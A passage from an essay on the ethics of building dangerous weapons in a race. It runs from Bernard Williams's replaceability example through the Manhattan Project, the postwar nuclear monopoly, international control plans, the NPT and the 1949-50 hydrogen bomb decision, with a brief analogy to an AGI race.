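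Neither the poll nor the three documents raised the question of whether to keep building the bomb, which Rotblat had answered in December.

### George the chemist

The replaceability argument holds that doing harmful work is permissible because someone worse would otherwise do it. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. In it, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague says that if he refuses, the job will certainly go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the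 research more zealously than George would.

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can easily argue that George should take the job. His family would be better off, and the weapons would arrive more slowly, than if he refused. Refusing would help nobody except perhaps George himself, who would avoid doing something he hates.

The case is harder if the keener man can find similar work elsewhere. Suppose he would advance these weapons by 10 units a year, while George would manage 6. If George's acceptance drives the keener man out of the field, the total falls from 10 to 6. But if the keener man has an even chance of getting a similar job in another laboratory, the expected total is 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 11, which is worse than if George had declined. George's acceptance reduces the expected total only if that chance is below 40 per cent. Williams avoids the problem by leaving the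 other job out of his story, but anyone who applies the argument to a real job has to deal with it.

Williams thought that George should refuse the job even on these facts. He objected to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that a person is just as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does himself. On that view, George would be responsible for the keener man's research if he turned the job down. Williams thought that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, and that a person's deepest commitments are part of who he is. If George must drop his opposition to these weapons whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce better results, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, and he loses his integrity.

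Williams didn't think that people should always put their integrity first. In a companion example, soldiers will kill twenty captives unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, and Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. He also didn't deny that people have some responsibility for the world around them. By contrast, the mathematician John von Neumann told Feynman on their Sunday walks at Los Alamos that people don't have to be responsible for the world they are in, and Feynman said this idea had made him a very happy man.

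Consequentialists can reply by counting George's misery at work among the bad consequences. Williams answered that George would be miserable because he thinks the work is wrong, so treating his distress as mere discomfort ignores the reason for it. Consequentialists can also point out that a fanatic has deep commitments too. The keener chemist might sincerely believe in his weapons, and we can't tell from integrity alone which of the two men ought to act on his convictions.

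Another reply is that George's refusal is self-indulgent, because he keeps his own conscience clear while strangers suffer the consequences. Jonathan Glover raised this worry in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. Williams later replied that a person who refuses need not be thinking about his own virtue. George may be thinking about what the weapons do to people.

But Glover thought that people who say "if I don't do it, someone else will" often overlook side effects, such as the example they set for others. He was harsher about the excuse that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager would notice losing one bean, but by the end every bowl is empty. If each bandit's share counted for nothing, none of them would have done any harm.

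### Applying the argument to Los Alamos

In Bernard Williams's example, George can keep a keener man out of a weapons research job by taking it himself. Building an American bomb would not have kept Germany from building one too. As Frisch, Peierls and Rotblat all understood, the bomb would instead allow a threat of retaliation if Germany used its own, and this was a reason to have it only as long as there might be a German bomb to deter.

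The individual scientist at Los Alamos was closer to George's position, since someone else could have done most people's work. But being replaceable gave him little reason to stay, because his replacement would probably have been another physicist much like him. He was also not there to slow the project down. In the weeks before the July test, after Germany had surrendered, the project urgently needed a calculation. Feynman asked his computing team whether they could do it, and they offered to work double shifts.

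One physicist's resignation probably would not have delayed the test, though fifty might have. Rotblat could not find out whether forty-nine colleagues felt as he did, because security had ordered him not to talk to them about leaving. That order was part of the reason that leaving on his own would change nothing.

The German threat was the main reason many of these scientists had joined, but almost nobody left when it disappeared. Ignorance explains some of this. The Franck Report describes living in "constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe, so the Chicago scientists had apparently not learned what Goudsmit concluded in November. That gave them a good excuse until May 1945, when everyone knew that Germany was beaten. Szilard's petition described the danger of a German atomic attack as "averted", but even its signers were asking how to use the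 bomb rather than whether to finish it.

Feynman's explanation is more likely. After deciding to join, the scientists never reconsidered whether to stay, because nothing obliged them to. Joining in 1942 could have been reasonable on the evidence of the time, even though the fear proved mistaken, but staying in 1945 needed a separate reason. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders draws the lesson that anyone who joins a race to build a dangerous technology should write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop. They should also keep checking how close the rival really is, so that they don't end up racing against no one. Einstein lacked that information in 1939, and he said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail.

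### Whether Japan and the post-war world supplied new reasons

A scientist who stayed could answer that the reason had changed and that the new one was good enough. People were still dying in the war with Japan. According to minutes in the Teaching American History collection, Admiral Leahy told a White House meeting on 18 June 1945 that the troops on Okinawa had suffered 35 per cent casualties, and he proposed using that rate to estimate casualties in an invasion of Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands. General Marshall put the assault force at 766,700, so the estimate would have been about 268,000 killed, wounded or missing. Admiral King expected far fewer, between the 31,000 casualties on Luzon and the roughly 42,000 on Okinawa, but even that many would be a serious reason to want the war over.

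But this is a different argument from the one that started the project. Nobody expected Japan to build an atomic bomb, and Rotblat told Makhijani that the scientists had never worried about it. There was no longer a rival to put in premise 1. A scientist who relied on the new argument had to defend using the bomb first, against a country that had no bomb to answer with. Frisch and Peierls had doubted that Britain could decently use it at all. As early as 1943, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind as a target instead of Germany. In September 1944, three months before Rotblat left, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb on Japan "after mature consideration". Some officials therefore already had a second purpose for the bomb while many scientists were still working on it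 because of Germany.

The post-war reasons were weaker, because informed people drew opposite conclusions from them. Some of the scientists whose views the panel reported thought that using the bomb would improve the prospects for preventing war, while the Franck committee thought it would start an arms race and spoil the chance of international control. If Rotblat remembered him correctly, Groves already saw the Soviet Union as the rival in place of Germany by March 1944. If a new rival could replace the old one, the argument that someone worse would build the bomb could be made for as long as the country had an enemy.

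New reasons can be sincere and even correct, but we should be suspicious when they arrive just as the old ones expire and support carrying on exactly as before. By 1945 many people had a stake in carrying on. In March, Roosevelt told Stimson he was worried about critics who said that the scientists had sold him a multibillion-dollar "lemon". Truman learned the details of the project two weeks after becoming president, and most of the advisers he inherited assumed that he would use the bomb. Groves later compared him to a little boy on a toboggan, who never had an opportunity to say yes and could only have said no.

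## The American nuclear monopoly and the states that kept the bomb

For four years after the war, the United States was the only country with the bomb. Truman had to justify keeping it from everyone else, and he did so in a speech in Central Park by calling it a sacred trust.

### What would make the bomb a trust

A trustee holds property for the benefit of someone else. Suppose a widow leaves her house to her ten-year-old daughter and names her own brother as trustee. The girl is the beneficiary. Her uncle has duties to her, such as keeping the house in repair and not letting it cheaply to his friends. If he fails, a court can make him repay the money or replace him.

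Truman had appointed his own country as trustee, and the law lets owners appoint themselves in a similar way. An owner can declare that he now holds his property for someone else, but from then on he owes the same duties as any other trustee and usually can't revoke the trust.

Truman named mankind as the beneficiary in his August broadcast, excerpted by the history website Bunk, saying that the trustees should prevent the bomb's misuse and turn it "into the channels of service to mankind". He had written similarly in *Truman's Diary Entry, 25 Jul 1945*, where he called the United States "the leader of the world for the common welfare" and thought it good for the world that neither Hitler's "crowd" nor Stalin's had discovered the bomb. The Soviet Union was still an ally, and he left that comparison out of the broadcast.

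James Forrestal, the secretary of the navy, saw the matter differently. At a cabinet meeting on 21 September he called the bomb "the property of the American people", according to a Department of Energy history, and did not want the government to give it away without their approval. If the bomb was their property, Americans could use it for their own benefit, which they could not do if they held it in trust for mankind.

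A trustee's basic duty is loyalty, which means not using the property for his own advantage. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped that the bomb's "implied threat", as Stimson put it in his diary, would make the Soviets easier to deal with at a conference in London that September. The reference site American Foreign Relations says that Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket unless the Soviets stopped stalling. In the Department of Energy's account, it was Molotov who asked Byrnes whether he had one in his side pocket. The Soviets conceded little, and Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon.

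Byrnes could have argued that a more cooperative Soviet Union would be good for mankind too. A trustee who gains from his position can usually argue that his beneficiaries gain as well, which is one reason courts are strict about trustees' loyalty.

The beneficiaries had no remedy against the United States, which had a veto in the United Nations Security Council. American voters could remove the president, but they were a small part of mankind, and many of the facts were kept secret from them. Time remarked that the Russians "would have to trust the peace-loving U.S."

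One outside check on American use of the bomb was the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. The Department of Energy's *First Steps toward International Control* explains that Britain and the United States promised not to use the bomb against a third party without each other's consent. By 1947 American officials saw this as a restriction on their foreign policy, and in December Britain gave up its right in return for technical help with peaceful uses of atomic energy. In November 1950, during the Korean War, Truman told reporters that there had always been "active consideration" of using the bomb. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, who no longer had the right to refuse consent, hurried to Washington. Truman said he prayed that he would never have to use the bomb, but he would not rule it out.

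In Truman's favour, the United States did not use the bomb again during its monopoly, even in 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin and American bombers moved to England. This is evidence for premise 4, that the group's judgement and motives will hold up under pressure, because no other country could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. But other countries still needed an outside check on the United States, since they couldn't know in advance that it would continue to hold back.

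### Stimson's case for approaching Moscow

Six weeks before the Navy Day speech, Stimson had proposed giving up part of the monopoly, which he had never expected to last. In his *Memorandum discussed with the President* of April 1945, he had told Truman that no other country could catch up for some years, but that the United States was practically certain to lose its lead eventually.

At Potsdam in July, he doubted that any agreement with the Soviet Union could be safe. In a memorandum he wrote there, included in the State Department's published records, he argued that policy in an autocracy "is tied up with the life of one man", whose successor may reverse it. He suggested considering how the American monopoly could help change the Soviet system.

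By September Stimson had changed his mind. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) argued that the Soviets would resent a demand for internal reform so much that reform would become less likely. He also argued that if the United States kept negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more suspicious and work harder to build their own. He thought they would get it in four to twenty years, but the date mattered far less to him than whether they were by then willing partners in keeping the peace.

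He proposed that the United States, after talking to Britain, make Moscow a direct offer. The United States would stop developing and making bombs if the Soviets and the British did the same, and would lock up its existing bombs if all three governments agreed never to use one without the consent of all three. They could share what they learned about civilian uses. A State Department paper pointed out that he had not suggested telling anyone how to make the weapon.

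Premise 3, that the group's judgement and motives are better than its rivals', assumes that the rivals' character is fixed. Stimson thought a rival's character depended partly on how the United States behaved towards it. He said the chief lesson of his long life was that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". If he was right, a country that treats its rival as untrustworthy may cause the behaviour it then cites as its reason for keeping control.

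Stimson admitted that he was gambling on Soviet good faith. There were grounds for doubting it, since Stalin had made a pact with Hitler in 1939 and in August 1945 had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. But Stimson expected the Soviets to get a bomb anyway, so he thought the main harm from misplaced trust would be that they got it a little sooner. That reasoning holds only if the United States could detect cheating in time to resume work. In June he had told Truman that an international committee would need complete power to inspect, but the September memorandum doesn't mention inspectors.

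He also wanted to keep smaller countries out of the first negotiations, partly because they had "not demonstrated their potential power or responsibility" in the war. France and China would join later. So he would have replaced one self-appointed trustee with three, because he considered them the powers that mattered.

When Stimson presented the plan to the cabinet on 21 September, his last day in office, the discussion turned to sharing information about the bomb, which was not the plan's main point. In polls that month, about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets. On 8 October Truman told reporters that if other countries caught up, they would have to do it "on their own hook", according to the Truman Library (1945) transcript. He added that sharing the engineering knowledge would do no good because nobody else had the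 industry to use it, but if that was true, there was also little reason to guard it.

At the same press conference he said that America could lead the world in applying the Golden Rule, by treating other nations as it would want to be treated. Americans would hardly have accepted a Soviet monopoly on the same terms. A study from the monopoly years, held in the archive of the human-rights group ICAAD, found no example in history of a powerful country voluntarily accepting such inferiority. It advised Americans to expect Soviet efforts to catch up, and to view them without suspicion or resentment.

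### A plan to take dangerous work away from governments

Vannevar Bush, the wartime research director, drafted a more cautious plan for Byrnes in November 1945. All nations would first open their laboratories to foreign scientists, then exchange practical information under inspection, and finally agree to use atomic energy only for peace. Byrnes asked what the United States should do with its bombs in the meantime. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves tentatively assumed that the country would keep making the explosive material, and suggested announcing a halt to bomb production once the talks had gone far enough.

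Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister adopted the substance of Bush's plan, and in January 1946 the UN created a commission to work out the details. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace such proposals back to one Niels Bohr made in July 1944. The proposal that followed Bush's went much further, and recent proposals for an international AI inspectorate often refer back to it.

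The State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, chaired the committee responsible for it. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity and flood-control agency in Tennessee, led the consultants, including Oppenheimer, who worked out the plan. The committee's instructions were to study the safeguards needed "to protect this Government", whereas a trustee for mankind would normally be told to protect people everywhere.

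The consultants began from the fact that a uranium mine or a plutonium plant looks much the same whether its owner wants electricity or bombs. If governments owned such plants and inspectors only visited, the inspectors would have to prove that material had gone missing or guess what the owner intended. The report therefore proposed to take the dangerous activities away from governments altogether:

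1. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, and would itself run the plants that could make material for bombs.
2. Governments and companies could do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors or using radioactive material in medicine.
3. The Authority would do its own research on atomic explosives, so that its staff would know at least as much as anyone trying to cheat.
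4. Any dangerous plant that the Authority did not run would be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not need to discover its purpose.
5. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the ones on its soil, it would still need perhaps a year to make bombs, and other countries would have plants of their own to fall back on.

Once in place, this system would not depend on anyone's good character, American or Soviet, but during the transition everyone else would have to trust the Americans to keep their word. The United States would release its knowledge in stages, and it could keep making bombs after it proposed the plan and after the Authority began work. It would have to stop at some later stage, which the report left to negotiation.

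### What Baruch changed and why the Soviet Union refused

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a wealthy financier, to present the plan to the UN commission in June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but was less insistent that it own the mines. His main change was to add punishment, possibly including atomic attack, for any country that broke its promise not to build nuclear weapons. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. According to American Foreign Relations, this broke an agreement Byrnes had made in Moscow the previous December, under which the commission would answer to the Security Council.

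Baruch also required the control system to be working, with punishments in place, before the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over the rest of its knowledge.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. All countries would sign a treaty to destroy their atomic weapons within three months, with no provision for inspection. Only the United States had such weapons, and Truman was unwilling to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that others could not arm.

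Each plan required the other side to take the first serious risk. If Baruch's plan had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would already have shown foreign inspectors its uranium deposits and much of its industry, and the United States would still have had its bombs. If Gromyko's had collapsed after three months, the United States would have had no bombs and would not have known how far Soviet scientists had got.

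The veto mattered so much to the Soviet Union because most UN members then sided with the United States. Without a veto, that majority could have voted to punish the Soviet Union. The Authority would also have run important plants on Soviet soil. Even after destroying its last bomb, the United States would still have had the only people who had ever built one.

American Foreign Relations blames Baruch for derailing the negotiations. But dropping the punishment clause would not have settled which side had to act first, and Stalin was already committed to building his own bomb. In December 1946 the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

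Meanwhile the United States went on making bombs. General Groves told the Senate that it should continue until a workable international policy existed, at a cost of about $500 million a year. Time's *The Atomic Age Sanctity Security* also quotes him as wanting inspectors who could go "into every man's house". That October the physicist Richard Tolman wrote a secret paper on whether the country should stop at once. According to Restricted Data's *Tolman on the immediate cessation of bomb manufacture* (2012), he warned that stopping with great publicity and later starting again would damage international relations. The blog notes that influential people could still consider stopping in 1946 but found it unthinkable within a few years.

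### How the monopoly shut out Britain

Truman asked Congress in October 1945 for a commission to control all atomic work in the United States, with penalties for breaking its security rules. He wanted the law passed promptly whatever happened in the international talks. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 created the commission and barred the government from sharing information about atomic weapons with any other country, including Britain.

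British scientists had done much to start the American programme, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to continue "full collaboration" after the war. They had kept their agreements secret, so most of the congressmen who voted for the Act did not know that it broke one, and Britain could not enforce the agreement.

Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. The British had many reasons for wanting it, including status. But Britain, America's closest ally, behaved much as Stimson had expected the Soviet Union to. Even allies can find it hard to accept a country's claim that the weapon is safest in its hands, particularly if they had thought the claim included them.

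### How long the monopoly lasted

American officials and scientists disagreed widely about how long their country's lead would last. The table gives some of their forecasts. The first comes from the Department of Energy and the others from *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Gordin's study of why most of the forecasts were wrong.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb | Implied year |
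|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and James Conant | September 1944 | Three or four years | 1947–48 |
| Groves | September 1945 | Seven to ten years at a peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps six years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | Five years | 1951 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950–53 |

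The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Bush and Conant had predicted a slightly earlier date, and nearly everyone else a later one. According to *American Foreign Relations*, the test came fifteen years sooner than Washington had anticipated, but only forecasts like Groves's were that far off.

Groves knew more than anyone else about building a bomb, and he knew that his organisation had secretly cornered 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. He also consulted industrialists. In *(W)Archives*, Houghton (2014) describes a May 1945 call to an official at the chemical company DuPont, who told Groves that workers at a Moscow plant had let the machinery "pound itself to death". The official also said that the Soviets would not live long enough to build a factory like the one DuPont had built for the bomb.

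But other industrialists often gave much lower figures than Groves, who seems to have remembered the contempt better than the estimates. DuPont's president thought the Soviets could build a plutonium plant in "at least four or five years" if they already had the basic plans. The president of Westinghouse thought a different kind of plant might be fully working after three years with German help.

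Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to predict that the Soviets would take longer to build a bomb, and that the shorter predictions were more accurate. He doesn't think the physicists who predicted a shorter time understood the Soviet Union better. Groves was right that shortages of uranium and industry would slow the Soviets, but he had not allowed for Stalin's power to force a ruined country to put the bomb first. He also didn't take account of Soviet spies, although he knew more about them than the other forecasters did.

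Forecasts of how long the monopoly would last tended to match what the forecaster wanted. Groves expected a long monopoly and thought it would give the United States a lasting advantage. Bush and Conant expected a short one and wanted international control. Their forecasts may have led to their policies, or the other way round. Gordin says that the air force, which would deliver American bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the navy, perhaps fearing it would become obsolete, expected a longer wait.

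In 1942 Compton assumed that German physicists were as good as his own colleagues, and overestimated the German project. Groves assumed that Soviet engineers were much worse than American ones, and underestimated the Soviet project. Both errors supported what the Americans were already doing. Groups should therefore be suspicious of forecasts that support what they already want to do, such as a forecast that a rival is close if they want to keep building, or far behind if they want to keep a monopoly.

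Truman had wanted to use the time to reach an international agreement. When the monopoly ended after four years, there was none.

### Two physicists who gave the bomb away

Theodore Hall was 18 when Los Alamos recruited him from Harvard. In October 1944, while on leave in New York, he contacted Soviet intelligence, and he later passed on information about the design of the plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had joined the British project and moved to Los Alamos with its scientists, supplied a much fuller account of the same bomb, and neither man knew the other was spying.

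Both men acted on moral self-trust at least as boldly as Truman did, but they rejected his conclusion that one country should keep the bomb.

Hall explained his reasons half a century later in a statement for *Bombshell* (1997), by the journalists Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel. He had feared that an American monopoly would be dangerous if a depression followed the war. He admitted that he had been wrong about the nature of the Soviet state and could easily have been wrong about what was necessary, but he still thought his younger self had been essentially right. He suggested that without a Soviet bomb, the United States might have dropped atomic bombs on China in 1949 or the early 1950s, although he conceded that this was hypothetical.

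Fuchs had a different reason. In his 1950 confession, he said he had had complete confidence in Soviet policy and had believed that the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to death. He was motivated by trust in a different government more than by opposition to a trusted government having exclusive control. He later doubted Soviet policy, but he could not take back the information he had already passed on.

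An obvious objection to both men is that nobody had given them the right to decide. A defender of Hall could reply that Koreans and Chinese had not given Truman the right to decide for them either. That is true, but American voters and courts could still restrain Truman to some extent, while nobody could restrain Hall. Doubts about Truman's authority over the rest of mankind do not show that Hall, who was a teenager, had more.

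Hall could also have opposed the monopoly without giving Stalin the bomb's secrets. Rotblat left the project and kept its secrets. Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, but they rejected the idea in September 1944. If Hall had known about Bohr's attempt, he could reasonably have said that persuading the leaders had failed. But he gave the information to one other state, which he later said he had misjudged, rather than to the world or an international body.

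The consequences are hard to assess. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence from the American project. All the spies together therefore saved it perhaps two or three years, and Hall alone saved it less. His spying could have prevented an atomic war only if it mattered that the Soviet Union had the bomb in those years.

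They might have in the Korean War, which began in June 1950. General Douglas MacArthur later said that he would have dropped 30 to 50 atomic bombs. *American Foreign Relations* lists several of Truman's reasons for not using the bomb, including the danger of atomic retaliation on South Korean cities with Soviet-supplied bombs, British disapproval, the need to keep bombs for a war in Europe, and the worry that the bomb would lose its power to deter if it failed to win the war. So Hall's argument has some support. But some historians think that having a bomb made Stalin more willing to approve the North Korean invasion, in which case the spies may have helped to start the war as well as to limit it.

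### The treaty that recognised five holders

France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The definition depended on when a country had first exploded a device, regardless of its government's wisdom or virtue.

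The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of their nuclear materials. In exchange, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy. Article VI requires every member to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer to a real trust than Truman's was. Most of the world's states have joined, so most of the beneficiaries have consented, although a weak country may have had little choice. The treaty also puts the duties in writing. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that governments must both pursue and conclude the disarmament negotiations it calls for.

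The International Court of Justice provides little remedy when nuclear-armed states fail to negotiate disarmament. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued nine nuclear-armed countries over this failure in 2014. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, because the other six countries had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed those three cases because no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it.

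Members can also complain at the treaty's review conferences, which are usually held every five years. But the conferences work by consensus, so an accused country can block any finding against it. The 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without an agreed final document. The nuclear powers can point out that the world had roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today. Critics answer that Article VI concerns disarmament, and that none of the five has given up all its nuclear weapons.

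### Who counts as responsible

India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to its prime minister, defended the tests that year in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He argued that the treaty permanently divided the world into countries entitled to nuclear weapons and countries that were not. He asked why deterrence should not work for India if the Western powers believed it kept them safe. He said India would prefer every country to disarm but would not accept a rule that protected only some.

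The five cannot easily answer the charge by claiming better judgement, because they would have to explain why the countries with the best judgement were also those that tested before 1967. Singh's comparison with apartheid has limits, since the treaty classifies states by a date and its members chose to join. His government also had an interest in calling the rule unjust, having just ignored it.

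In *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson identified four reasons Westerners commonly gave for distrusting nuclear weapons in the developing world: the countries are too poor to afford them, deterrence between them would be unstable, they lack the technical skill to keep weapons safe, and their governments are too immature or fanatical. Gusterson argued that each reason could also apply to the established nuclear powers. On technical skill, for example, American aircraft carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968.

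American officials had earlier talked about the Soviet Union in this way. Groves heard that its mechanics ruined their machines, and Houghton reports that Truman, on learning of the 1949 test, wondered how "those Asiatics" had managed it. Forty years later, Western strategists often described the Soviet Union as a dependable partner in deterrence. That change came partly from experience, because the superpowers had by then avoided nuclear war for decades. But a state that has just acquired the bomb cannot have such a record, and the United States had none in 1945.

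Gusterson's argument shows that people apply these standards unevenly, but not that all governments are equally safe with nuclear weapons. A country in a civil war, wherever it is, is more likely to lose control of a weapon than a stable country.

A better reply to Singh relies on the number of nuclear-armed countries, not their character. Suppose each one has a 1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophic accident or unauthorised launch, independently of the others. With five such countries, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. With nine, the number today, it is about 8.6 per cent. The number of pairs that could fight each other also rises, from 10 to 36. On these figures, each additional nuclear-armed country makes the world more dangerous even if it is exactly as careful as the others.

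The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that nuclear weapons make governments more cautious, so a slow spread of them might prevent wars. Scott Sagan replied that military organisations make mistakes and hide them, even when their leaders want to be careful. If Sagan is right, a small number of nuclear states is safer. But Waltz's argument explains why India, which had a nuclear-armed neighbour, did not feel safer without the bomb, and why other countries in that position may not either.

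The argument that fewer nuclear states are safer justifies a limit on their number, but not a choice of which states they should be. The five already have the weapons and nobody can make them disarm, which may be a good practical reason for starting with them. It doesn't give them a right to stay, and the same argument is a reason to go from five holders to four. The burden of keeping the number low falls on the countries that go without the weapons, and the Article VI promise to negotiate towards disarmament is a large part of what they received in return. The weaker the five's claim to better judgement, the more they depend on keeping that promise.

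## The hydrogen bomb decision and Robert Dahl's case against guardians

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly and left Truman to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb. Physicists at Los Alamos had suggested during the war that an atomic bomb could ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and so release far more energy. Officials called the weapon "the Super", and for four months a small number of scientists, soldiers and politicians argued over it in secret. They all served the same government, so they could not settle the argument by comparing their country's character with a rival's.

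### The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American programme, had a committee of nine outside advisers. *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) quotes the law that assigned the committee to advise on "scientific and technical matters".

Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949, with Oppenheimer in the chair. They put the chance of producing a working hydrogen bomb within five years at better than even (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Deuterium was cheap, and anyone who could ignite it could keep adding more, so the explosion was limited only by what a ship or aircraft could carry. One bomb might devastate hundreds of square miles. None of the eight would endorse a high-priority programme. They also asked for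 more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they were not against nuclear weapons in general.

Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wrote that the United States should never produce a hydrogen bomb because it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that building one would not deter the Soviets from building their own, that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with, and that the country could set an example by holding back. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

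The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back. In his covering letter, Oppenheimer mentioned Seaborg's absence but not his opinion.

Most of the arguments in the two annexes were moral or political. Oppenheimer and Fermi made these arguments in 1949 even though they had belonged to the Scientific Panel, which in 1945 disclaimed special competence in such matters and supported using the atomic bomb.

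### The case for building it

Lewis Strauss, a former banker and one of the five commissioners, had started the campaign on 5 October with a memorandum calling for "a quantum jump". The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez soon made the same case, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. Nobody could have chosen between the two sides by comparing qualifications, since Lawrence had a Nobel Prize, as Fermi and Rabi did, and he too had sat on the 1945 panel.

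Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued that the Soviet Union, a "government of atheists", was unlikely to give up the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds and might already be well on the way to having it. If the United States renounced the bomb, the Soviets could end up as its only owners, and if it later changed its mind, they might see hostile intent in the reversal. He also reminded Truman that the 1945 panel had recommended research on fusion bombs, with a possible thousandfold increase in power, and that some of its members were now objecting to the result.

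Teller took a different position in public. In March 1950 he wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was not the scientist's job to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb or how to use it, because that responsibility belonged to the American people and their representatives. By then he had spent months lobbying for the bomb, and the public had taken no part in the decision.

On 9 November, Lilienthal (1949) sent Truman the commissioners' own views in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. All five accepted eleven technical premises, including that the Soviets could probably develop the weapon about as fast as the Americans. David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth nevertheless advised against building it, while Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted a secret approach to Moscow on arms control and, if that failed, a programme to build the bomb. Since the commissioners agreed on the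 physics, they must have disagreed about other things, chiefly how the Soviets would behave and what risks were worth taking.

Smyth, a physicist, was unusual in writing that he was "keenly aware" of his lack of special competence in such questions. He doubted that even the wisest could predict events, and his advice reflected that doubt. He argued that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed, and he asked for an early review of any decision not to build.

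### Seven minutes at the White House

Truman asked Lilienthal, Dean Acheson (now secretary of state) and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence, to advise him. Johnson bypassed the other two and sent Truman the generals' paper directly, according to Oxford University Press's blog. In that paper, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviets to have the weapon when the United States did not. They had also told Johnson that the scientists were exceeding their jurisdiction by suggesting strategy, according to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. The generals were right about the law, but neither they nor the scientists had special competence in weighing the lives of foreign civilians.

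Truman met his three advisers for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. In his public announcement, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), he said only that the commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

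Truman asked what the Russians could do. Whether they would do it, and whether the United States then had to match them, were separate questions. Later evidence supports Truman on whether they would. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or as weakness, so the six advisers were probably wrong to hope that the Soviets would follow an American example. Strauss thought that the decision had come "in the very nick of time", but he was probably wrong that the United States had to hurry. The physicist Herbert York later compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the Americans could have waited for the first Soviet test and still had time to catch up.

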